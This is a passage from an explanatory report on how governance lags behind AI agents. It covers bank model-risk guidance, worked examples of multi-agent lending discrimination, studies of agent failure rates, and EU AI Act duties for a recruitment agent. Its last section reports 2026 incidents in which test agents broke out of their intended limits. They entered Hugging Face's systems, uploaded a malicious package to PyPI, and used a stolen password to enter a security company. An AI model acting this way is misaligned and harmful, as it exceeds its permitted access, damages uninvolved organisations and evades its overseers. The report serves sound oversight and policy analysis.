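The 2011 guidance suited models that give the same output for the same input and change only when the bank changes them. An agent may take different steps on two identical applications, and its developer may update the underlying model at any time. American Banker's opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the exclusion but accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Agents have also been improving so quickly that detailed instructions for testing them could be out of date within months.

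Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Similarly, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

The American Banker column's main objection is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work on one process, each agent's output becomes another's input, and there may be nobody responsible for an error that passes between them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the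 opposite direction from the federal agencies.

The case for exclusion is convincing for detailed testing methods but much weaker for combined risk. A bank can compare its overall approval rates across groups without knowing how any agent works, and advice to do so would not go out of date with the next model. Regulators had already asked banks to consider interactions between models in the 2011 guidance. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain this part of the lag very well.

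### A proof that local checks are not enough

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a paper from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, proves that a system can break a collective rule even when every component passes its own check on every decision (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026). The proof is a counterexample in symbols, which is easier to follow with numbers.

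Suppose two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy. In both, true creditworthiness r follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Members of one group have long credit histories. Members of the other have thin files, meaning that lenders have few past loans or accounts to examine, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending agent is cautious and subtracts the uncertainty s from its estimate:

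score = r − s, with s = 0.2 for long histories and s = 0.6 for thin files.

The agent approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant with a long history therefore needs a true creditworthiness of at least 0.2, and one with a thin file needs at least 0.6. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the approval rates are:

- long histories: 1 − Φ(0.2) ≈ 42%
- thin files: 1 − Φ(0.6) ≈ 27%.

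With a thousand applicants in each group, the bank approves about 421 people with long histories and 274 with thin files. The local check tests whether an agent gives the same decision to any two applicants with the same score, and every agent passes. But if two applicants both have a true creditworthiness of 0.4, the one with a long history scores 0.2 and gets the loan, while the one with a thin file scores −0.2 and doesn't. The check misses this because it compares applicants only after the agent has subtracted the uncertainty. If the bank also limits the difference in approval rates to five percentage points, the actual difference of about 15 points breaks that rule.

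The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The same arithmetic works with a single agent, so the example shows a weakness in the check more than a danger of having many agents. The gap also doesn't prove that the bank broke the law. Having a thin file is not a protected characteristic, although it may be more common among groups such as younger applicants or recent immigrants. A lender can also have a legitimate reason to be cautious about uncertain estimates.

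In a different example, the failure does come from combining parts. Suppose an application must pass an identity check, a fraud screen and a credit decision, each run by a separate agent. This time the bank checks the gap in pass rates between two groups at every stage and allows up to five points. Each agent passes 90% of one group and 86% of the other, a four-point gap that is within the limit. If results at the three stages are independent, 0.9³ = 72.9% of the first group get a loan, compared with 0.86³ = 63.6% of the second, an overall gap of 9.3 points. The bank could set a tighter limit for each stage, but it would need to know how many stages there are and recalculate whenever someone adds another.

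### Two constructed simulations

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also ran two simulations with synthetic data, which are demonstrations rather than field evidence. The agents follow fixed mathematical rules and contain no language models. The researchers do not claim that Santander uses the system they propose.

In the first, 200 credit agents assessed two equally creditworthy groups over 400 steps. Their estimates were about twice as noisy for the group with thin credit files. The agents all responded to the same signal about losses on the bank's loans, and the simulation made them more cautious over time. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points with no violations of the local check. With an added monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious agents, the gap stayed at 5.2 points, just above the chosen limit of 5.

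Much of this follows from the design. The simulation took rising caution as an input, so it shows what happens if agents grow more cautious together, but not how often they do. The monitor also measured the gap exactly and immediately. Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, so a real bank would often have to estimate a racial gap from names and addresses.

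The second simulation tested whether a monitor could give early warning before agents did something forbidden. The simulated agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of which was prohibited. At first they only changed how often they took the permitted actions, and later they began to take the prohibited one. One monitor counted prohibited actions. The other compared the whole mix of actions with the mix the bank expected, using the statistic

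M₂ = 1 − D / log 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. M₂ is 1 when the observed and expected mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

At the same rate of false alarms, the M₂ monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the simple counter. This difference is largely due to a 70-step period the researchers built in, during which only the permitted actions changed. If agents moved straight to prohibited actions, M₂'s advantage could disappear. M₂ can also miss discrimination if a bank tracks only total approvals and refusals, because those totals could stay constant while approvals shifted from one group to another.

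### Six ways the whole can fail

The researchers sort such failures into six kinds. The banking examples below are illustrative, and the last column lists records that could reveal each problem.

| Kind of failure | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Every agent treats equal scores equally, but approval rates differ widely between groups | Results by group across all applications |
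| Interaction | Pricing agents at two lenders learn that neither gains by undercutting the other | Prices and their timing at both lenders |
| Shared environment | All agents respond to the same rise in defaults by refusing people with thin files | Changes that occur in many agents at once |
| Information passed between agents | A fraud agent saves a guess in shared memory and a credit agent treats it as a fact | Messages and shared memory |
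| Combined permissions | One agent may change a customer's address and another may post a new card to the address on file, so together they can send a card to a thief | The full sequence of actions and permissions |
| Accountability | A refused applicant asks for the reason, and each agent's owner can explain only one step | A named person responsible for the final decision |

The table mixes causes with results. For example, agents that share a loss signal may produce an approval gap that nobody can explain, and that failure would belong in three rows. The table is still useful for deciding what to record. A bank could keep perfect logs of every application and still miss an approval gap if nobody compared the groups. Approval statistics would never reveal the misdirected card, because it is a single case in which each agent used a valid permission. A rule on whole sequences of actions could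 forbid that combination.

Exhaustive checking in advance is not a realistic alternative. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a result showing that it is computationally intractable in general to decide whether a sequential decision process can ever produce an outcome for which no agent is responsible. A bank might be able to check a small, fixed workflow exhaustively, but not a large one that keeps changing.

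### How errors add up in long chains

The problems so far can occur even if no agent makes a mistake. Agents do make mistakes, and a long chain gives them more opportunities. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all succeed is pⁿ. With 20 steps that are each right 99% of the time,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so about 18% of tasks contain at least one error. With 100 steps, only about 37% of tasks are free of errors. To make a 20-step chain succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to be right about 99.95% of the time, or fail once in 2,000 attempts.

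Steps are not independent when they rely on the same model, document or database, but this may help the chain as a whole. If each of the 20 steps is right 99% of the time, the chain succeeds on 99% of tasks when all the steps fail on the same tasks, and on 80%, the worst possible result, when no two steps fail on the same task. The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case. The formula also ignores later steps that correct earlier errors, which would raise the success rate.

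Shared errors do much more damage when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose a lending agent makes a mistake on 10 in every 1,000 applications, and a reviewing agent misses a tenth of those mistakes. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the mistakes, one application in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But if both agents read the same incorrect income record, the reviewer may miss every mistake the record causes. If all the lending agent's mistakes come from such records, the reviewer may catch none of them, leaving 10 in 1,000 unnoticed. The mistakes are also likely to affect similar customers, such as those whose employers report income in an unusual format.

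There are few figures on how far errors spread in real systems. The American Banker column cites a finding by Galileo that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Galileo sells tools for monitoring AI, so it has an interest in the problem, and the figure would depend heavily on how the agents were connected.

### What happens with real language-model agents

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues read records of agents at work in seven popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, called MAST. In an early version of the study, based on more than 200 records, they attributed 41.77% of failures to system design and specification, 36.94% to problems between agents and 21.30% to poor checking of the work, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).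 Problems between agents included conflicting assumptions and information that one agent failed to pass on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the human annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues later expanded the collection to more than 1,600 records.

The 37% is a share of failures, not of tasks. The study covered general-purpose frameworks and did not include any bank's lending system. The models behind the agents are also old now. A stronger model might coordinate better, or it might make fewer mistakes of other kinds, which would make coordination a larger share of the remaining failures.

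Later studies have tested the classification more than the percentage. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with a broader set of 65 failure types, drawn partly from problems developers reported on GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no equivalent in MAST. The researchers examined 50 of these failures individually and judged that 39 did not fit MAST. All 14 MAST types had a counterpart in the larger set, and MAST made finer distinctions between coordination problems. The original categories seem to describe real failures, but they leave out many that developers encounter when building and maintaining agent systems.

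The mix of failures also varies greatly between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed cases from three open-source systems. Incorrect code caused 48% of failures in one system, 46% in another and none in the third. In the third, almost 95% of failures came from missing an important record or sending faulty data queries. The samples were probably small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 29, 19 and 39 failures.

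In October 2026, *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to new failures by agents that could consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, many failures arose between agents when the agent did not choose when to consult the stronger model. In particular, agents often ignored the advice they received. Failures between agents were less common on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. A bank therefore can't use 37% as an estimate for its own agents and would have to count failures in its own records.

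*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) studied agents built on three models and found faulty checking far more often in failed runs than in successful ones (66% against 14% for Gemini 3 Flash). With another of the models, half of the successful runs also contained faulty checking, so a successful run did not prove that the checking had worked. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing groups of agents that pursued a business goal. This is closer to the banking problem, because a group of lending agents could become better at making profitable loans while treating some applicants worse.

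In most of these experiments, one team had assembled the agents and could inspect them completely. There is less evidence on agents with different owners and private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a classification for such systems, but it relies on other AI agents to label the failures, and the researchers acknowledge that those agents may have missed some.

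### How much of this is new

A bank run entirely by people can fail in the same way. Suppose its marketing department advertises mainly to existing customers, its branches ask for payslips that self-employed people don't have, and its underwriters apply one income rule to everybody. Each department follows its policy, yet the bank lends very little in one part of the city. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are not unique to multi-agent systems and that uneven measurement is a well-known problem in fairness research. Cemri and colleagues also compared agents with human organisations, arguing that better models would not be enough because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

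Agents make parts of the old problem worse. Fifty loan officers have different habits, so some of their errors cancel out, but fifty copies of one agent are likely to make the same error, and they can make it on thousands of applications before the bank's next quarterly review. A human department usually changes its policy through a meeting or a memo, but an outside tool can change without notice after the bank has approved it, as Kraishan found in the MCP registry.

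Agents, however, are easier to test than employees. A bank can run the same application through its agents hundreds of times, change one detail and measure the effect on the decision. It can't do this reliably with employees, who would remember the file. The test covers the whole process only if it includes every agent, including vendors' agents, and the bank has to repeat it when any of them changes.

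A bank that owns its lending agents is also in a better position than the furniture maker in the invoice example, because it can see every decision and has the authority to stop the process. In practice, though, it may not be able to stop it. In June, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) described a study that found most banks unprepared to stop or report a malfunctioning AI model. The study was by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. With several agents, a switch for each model may not be enough. If a bank turns off its fraud agent but not its credit agent, the credit agent can keep approving loans without that safeguard.

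## The EU AI Act: duties assigned by role, applied to agents

The European Union's AI Act covers agents, unlike US bank regulators' guidance on models, although it never defines the word. It gives separate duties to the company that makes a model, the company that sells a system built on it and the organisation that uses the system. The strictest duties apply only to certain uses, such as recruitment, and will not start until December 2027. Even then, the companies that make an agent's tools will be bound by them only through contracts.

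### Eighty months from proposal to duty

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states negotiated the text for three years and then gave companies time to prepare. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. The National Law Review reported that the amendment delayed the duties for uses such as employment and credit assessment from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

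| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for technical standards | 25 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties start for general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement and transparency duties start | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties start for listed high-risk uses | 80 |
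| August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products | 88 |

These months are counted from the proposal, but governance lag starts at first use. Companies were using AI in recruitment before 2021, and Amazon had already abandoned a tool that marked down CVs mentioning women's activities (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The lag for AI in hiring generally will therefore be more than 80 months. For agents that reach their tools through MCP, it will be about three years, counted from the protocol's release. EU law on discrimination and data protection applied throughout, so applicants always had some protection, but no rule required anyone to test, log and oversee the system.

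Changes in technology explain part of the first forty months. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and wrote them so broadly that the EU needed a separate code of practice to spell them out. Nobody has measured how many months this added. Agents did not delay the Act, because they came into wide use only after it became law.

The postponement had more to do with late standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications. They were supposed to finish by April 2025, sixteen months before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. By mid-2026, they expected to finish in the last quarter of that year, a delay about as long as the postponement of the duties. Gardhouse and colleagues call the late standards a key factor in the postponement.

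The amendment also had political causes. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) connects it with debates about Europe's competitiveness and its poor record in commercialising digital innovation. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed letting the duties start earlier if the standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies certainty but meant that finishing the standards early would no longer bring the duties forward.

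The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, about a fifth of the time the Act took. It was a much shorter text, but EU lawmakers can evidently work quickly when companies face a deadline. At the slowest doubling rate considered earlier, the length of tasks agents can handle would grow almost fivefold during the sixteen-month postponement.

### Three roles and a list of uses

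The first role is the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products. The provider must document the model for those companies. The law treats the most capable models as possible sources of "systemic risk", and their providers must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it.

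Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, reproduces the definitions of the other two roles. A system provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

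*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to common kinds of agent. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices is not, unless it also judges creditworthiness. Almost none of the duties described below would therefore apply to the furniture maker's payment chain, however much money it moved.

### A recruitment agent from four companies

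Suppose an employer, D, receives 600 applications for a job. It uses an agent from a software company, B, to read the CVs, rank the applicants, book interviews and send rejections. The agent runs on company A's general-purpose model, which counts as a systemic-risk model. The agent calls a tool server run by company C to check degrees and professional licences.

| Duty | A: model provider | B: system provider | D: deployer |
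|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Systemic risks of the model (Article 55) | Risks of the whole system, throughout its life (Article 9) | A fundamental-rights assessment, but only if D is a public body or provides public services (Article 27) |
| Keep logs | No duty for this use | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls (Articles 12 and 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
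| Provide human oversight | No duty for this use | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Assign competent people with the authority to act (Article 26) |
| Report serious incidents | To the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator (Article 55) | To the national authority (Article 73) | To B first, then to the authorities (Article 26) |

C has none of these duties. Most of the risk work falls on B, which must examine the complete system, including the model and tools it bought from others. If D is an ordinary private company, it does not have to assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights, although data-protection law may require a separate assessment.

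The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists other obligations for D. D must follow B's instructions, monitor the agent and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If D has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform B and the authorities and suspend use.

A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against applicants could therefore qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, B must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of B or D becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

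Almost none of these duties apply yet. The reporting article formally began to apply in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules on those systems do not start until December 2027, so B probably has nothing to report before then. A's duties already apply, and if the agent chats with applicants, it must make clear that it is an AI system.

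The division of duties also depends on how B sells its product. Suppose B offers a general office assistant and D decides to screen CVs with it. D becomes the system's provider and takes on B's duties because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, B must then hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give D access for testing. B is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, in which case D would have to meet the provider's duties without B's help.

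The Commission has tried to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk rules with a token disclaimer. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A single line in the terms would not be enough if the provider's other material showed that people could readily use the product for recruitment.

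### Regulating a product whose parts keep changing

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act regulates discrete artefacts (models and systems) as if their risks were fixed when they went on sale. But an agent's risks depend heavily on where it works, which tools it can call and what permissions it has, all of which its owner can change after the sale.

This criticism is weaker when the use itself is on the high-risk list. B's agent is high-risk because it screens applicants, whatever its architecture. Nannini and colleagues point out that lawmakers deliberately chose a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular design. They advise a provider to start by listing everything its agent can do, the systems it connects to, the data that flows between them and the people it affects. Such a list would capture most of the risks that Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act does not cover,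 at least when B first writes it.

Keeping the list up to date is harder. Suppose that six months later D connects the agent to a tool that searches applicants' social media. If B did not plan for this in its original assessment, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, the change is a "substantial modification" and D becomes the provider. If B did plan for such tools, D remains a deployer. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

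General-purpose agents fit the Act less well, because the same product might draft a press release and assess a job applicant. Classification was difficult even before agents became common. In the AppliedAI Initiative's 2023 study of 106 AI uses, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

Laws in California and New York base duties on the developer rather than the product. This avoids some arguments about classification, but the laws cover only large developers. They could apply to A but not to B, which may be a small company selling an agent that affects thousands of applicants.

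### Responsibility spread over many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in a 1996 paper. Gardhouse and colleagues find the same problem in agents, where no company has a complete view of the risk.

Suppose C's server used to return "not checked" when it could not verify a foreign degree, but after an update it returns "not found". B's agent, which B tested before the update, treats "not found" as a sign of a false claim and ranks those applicants lower. C does not know how its customers use the results, A can see only the text that passes through its model, and D sees a shortlist that looks reasonable.

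The Act settles part of this. B is responsible for the whole system's compliance, even if the mistake began at C. But knowledge in this example is scattered far more than legal responsibility, so B has to answer for a change it may not know about.

As with the forged invoice, an investigator may need records from several companies to establish the cause. The Act reduces this difficulty by accepting an incomplete first report and a causal link that is only reasonably likely. B must then investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirement for a system provider to report the results. Other employers that use C's server might never learn what went wrong.

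Supervision is divided too. The AI Office supervises A, while national authorities supervise B and D. If A also made the agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the system. National authorities can demand documents and data, inspect premises and have a system withdrawn from the market, so they could reconstruct much of the chain after an incident, but they would not monitor it while it ran. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, and they have many duties besides supervising agents.

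### What a contract with the toolmaker can do

The third criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is that toolmakers such as C fall outside the Act's main categories because they are neither model providers nor system providers. That is correct, but Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with tools, services or components to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

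An agreement could prevent the failure with foreign degrees if C promised to announce any change in its answers two weeks ahead and to keep the old version running while B repeats its tests. MCP provides no such assurance, as Kraishan showed by counting silent changes in the registry. But Article 25(4) works only if B and C sign an agreement, and in several cases they will not.

- C may publish its tool under a free and open-source licence. The Act then exempts C from the agreement, although B remains responsible for the system.
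- The agent may find a service while it is running, such as a search engine or a public register. Schnurr notes that the service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and that B would have trouble getting a written agreement.
- C may depend on suppliers of its own, such as a foreign database of degrees. Article 25(4) is largely silent on how their information should reach B.

If B had to make an agreement with every supplier in the chain, and had five direct suppliers with four suppliers each, it would need 25 agreements, twenty of them with companies it may never have heard of. Schnurr recommends that information follow the existing contracts instead. B would deal with its five suppliers, and each of them with its own four. The total is still 25, but every agreement is between companies that already do business with each other. The drawback is that a warning from the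 foreign database reaches B only if C understands its importance and passes it on.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let other suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms of service. Without such limits, he argues, rules meant for a few sensitive uses could spread to ordinary digital services, and some suppliers might withdraw. This concern is reasonable, but under his proposal Article 25(4) would not cover many of the tools that an agent finds for itself. The research series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

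A stricter reading would allow B's agent to use only tools covered by an agreement or by the open-source exemption. The agent would be less flexible, but B could name every service that influenced a ranking. This trade-off seems acceptable in recruitment, where an agent rarely needs to discover new tools. In finance, the EU goes beyond contracts and oversees some technology suppliers directly.

Public information is a poor substitute for an agreement. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Leon Staufer and colleagues documented 30 deployed agents using published material and correspondence with developers, and found that most developers shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. An employer comparing recruitment agents could seldom learn from such material how a product, let alone the tools behind it, had performed in tests.

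### What the code of practice adds

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how companies like A can meet their duties. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

The code addresses some of the criticism about artefacts. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, A must test a systemic-risk model in ways that bring out what it can do in practice, including as part of a larger system with tools. Testing only single questions and answers would therefore not comply with the code. The code also lists collusion and failures of coordination with other AI systems as possible sources of risk.

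Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These do not include unfair hiring. A must also look for other systemic risks, but these have to come from capabilities specific to the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can rank applicants unfairly. A also cannot test its model with C's server and D's applicants, because it does not know about either.

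The code mentions safeguards for groups of agents, such as ways to identify them, communication protocols and incident monitoring, but it lets each provider decide whether these safeguards are suitable. It improves testing of one layer but leaves the connections between layers mostly to B.

### Overseeing steps that nobody sees

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The overseer must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

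These requirements suit a system that produces one result for a person to review. If B's agent takes twelve steps for each of the 600 applications, it produces 7,200 intermediate results. Reading each for ten seconds would take 20 hours, so D's recruiter will look at the shortlist instead. The recruiter can reject the shortlist or stop the agent but has no reason to suspect that "not found" pushed a good applicant down to 412th place.

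Gardhouse and colleagues think lawmakers were naive to assume people could follow an agent's behaviour in real time and reverse its actions. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it, and a system can't return to a safe state if none exists, as when D has already sent a rejection letter.

For recruitment, B could solve some of these problems through design. The agent could hold all rejections until a recruiter approves them, which costs little because applicants already wait for days. The recruiter could also check a random sample of the people the agent wants to reject. If the faulty degree check affected one in twenty of them, a sample of 40 would include at least one affected file with a probability of

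1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

The recruiter would still have to recognise the error, so the file should show C's actual answer alongside the final score. Since Article 14 requires measures that match the risk and the level of autonomy, B could reasonably argue that sampling and delayed rejections satisfy it. The argument would be weaker for an agent that takes an irreversible action at every step or passes work to agents that B cannot stop.

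The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has some exceptions for policing and border control, and it does not apply to hiring.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that deployers are not required to carry out the oversight measures that providers design. That seems too strong, because D must follow B's instructions, and Article 26 refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider." But D is free to organise the work as it likes, so it could assign one trained recruiter to a hundred vacancies and claim to have complied.

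### The unfinished standard and the Commission's advice

The draft standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, should make Article 14 more precise. In January 2026 it was a confidential working draft that had not gone out for public comment. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish by the end of the year and had agreed to skip a stage for the most delayed drafts. A company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

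Nannini and colleagues could not discuss the draft standard's wording, but they argue that any standard on overseeing systems that act in many steps will have to cover the steps nobody sees. The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati make a similar criticism, but both work at The Future Society, so their view is not independent of the organisation's.

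The European Commission's main advice on agents is a short page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* In the late July 2026 version, the Commission held that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. It added that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards designating it as a systemic risk. But it described its views on agents as "only preliminary" and offered no advice on agents that pass work between companies.

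The Commission also issued final transparency guidelines in July 2026. They include wording specifically on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. The guidelines cover matters such as telling people they are dealing with AI. They would help an applicant who chats with B's agent, but not one with a degree that C failed to find.

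Guidance on responsibilities between suppliers would be more useful for agent chains. The AI Office planned to produce it during 2026, along with guidance on incident reports, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The incident guidance was already late by then, since the Act had set a deadline of August 2, 2025, and the Commission had published only a draft, on September 26. In June 2026, Schnurr was still asking for guidance on what a provider may demand from its suppliers and how far up the chain the duty extends. The AI Office may also publish model contract terms, which would save companies like B and C from drafting their own, but the Act does not require the Office to write them or companies to use them.

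## The 2026 incidents in which test agents entered other companies' systems

The companies in the recruitment example had at least chosen to do business with one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their intended limits and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not tell who was behind it. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. At least two of the companies affected by Anthropic's models had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

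### Who knew what about Hugging Face

The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected it with its own monitoring, removed the intruder and told law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not know which model had produced them or who was running it. On July 20, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, still identified the intruder only as an autonomous agent.

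OpenAI had records that Hugging Face lacked. Its security team had noticed unusual activity on its own network, but Hugging Face was already containing the damage by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the ones involved on July 21. The statement gives no date for OpenAI's first discovery, so it does not show how long the company held information that Hugging Face needed.

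| Party | What it could see at first | When it learned the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own test and network | By July 21 |
| Hugging Face | The intruder's actions inside its systems | Between July 16 and July 21 |
| Owners of four accounts on other services that the agents also used | At most, activity on their own service | When OpenAI notified them, which it was still doing on July 28 |
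| Outside investigators | What the companies gave them | During July and August |
| EU AI Office | What OpenAI reported to it | When OpenAI reported |
| The public | Hugging Face's notice of July 16 | July 21 for the developer's name, August 26 for the technical reports |

The outside investigators were the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They came closest to seeing both halves, but they were working with OpenAI and depended on it for access. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not given a date. The report came out on August 26 alongside one from the independent researchers. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

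A safeguard at the model-provider layer also hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its log with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords in the log from reaching another company.

### Who had to tell whom

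Under the EU AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI did inform the Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Whether OpenAI had to is less clear, because the Act's definition of a serious incident might well cover an intrusion that exposed customers' personal data but might not cover one that only copied the answers to a test.

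Data-protection law puts the main reporting duty on the company whose systems were entered. An organisation that holds personal data in the EU generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to report it to a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty applies even if the organisation does not know who the intruder was.

Neither duty requires the developer to warn the company its agent entered. Another law or a contract may require a warning in a particular case, but under these two duties the companies send separate reports to separate authorities. The AI Office supervises the model, the data regulator asks about personal data, and the police investigate possible crimes. An official with only one of the reports would have known only what the company that sent it knew about the incident.

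California, New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. LawAI cites recent assessments that suggest US state laws may be poorly equipped to handle incidents like this one.

### Four incidents that nobody reported

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

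In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's systems. PyPI's operators could remove the package, but they could not see what happened on those systems or know that a test was behind it.

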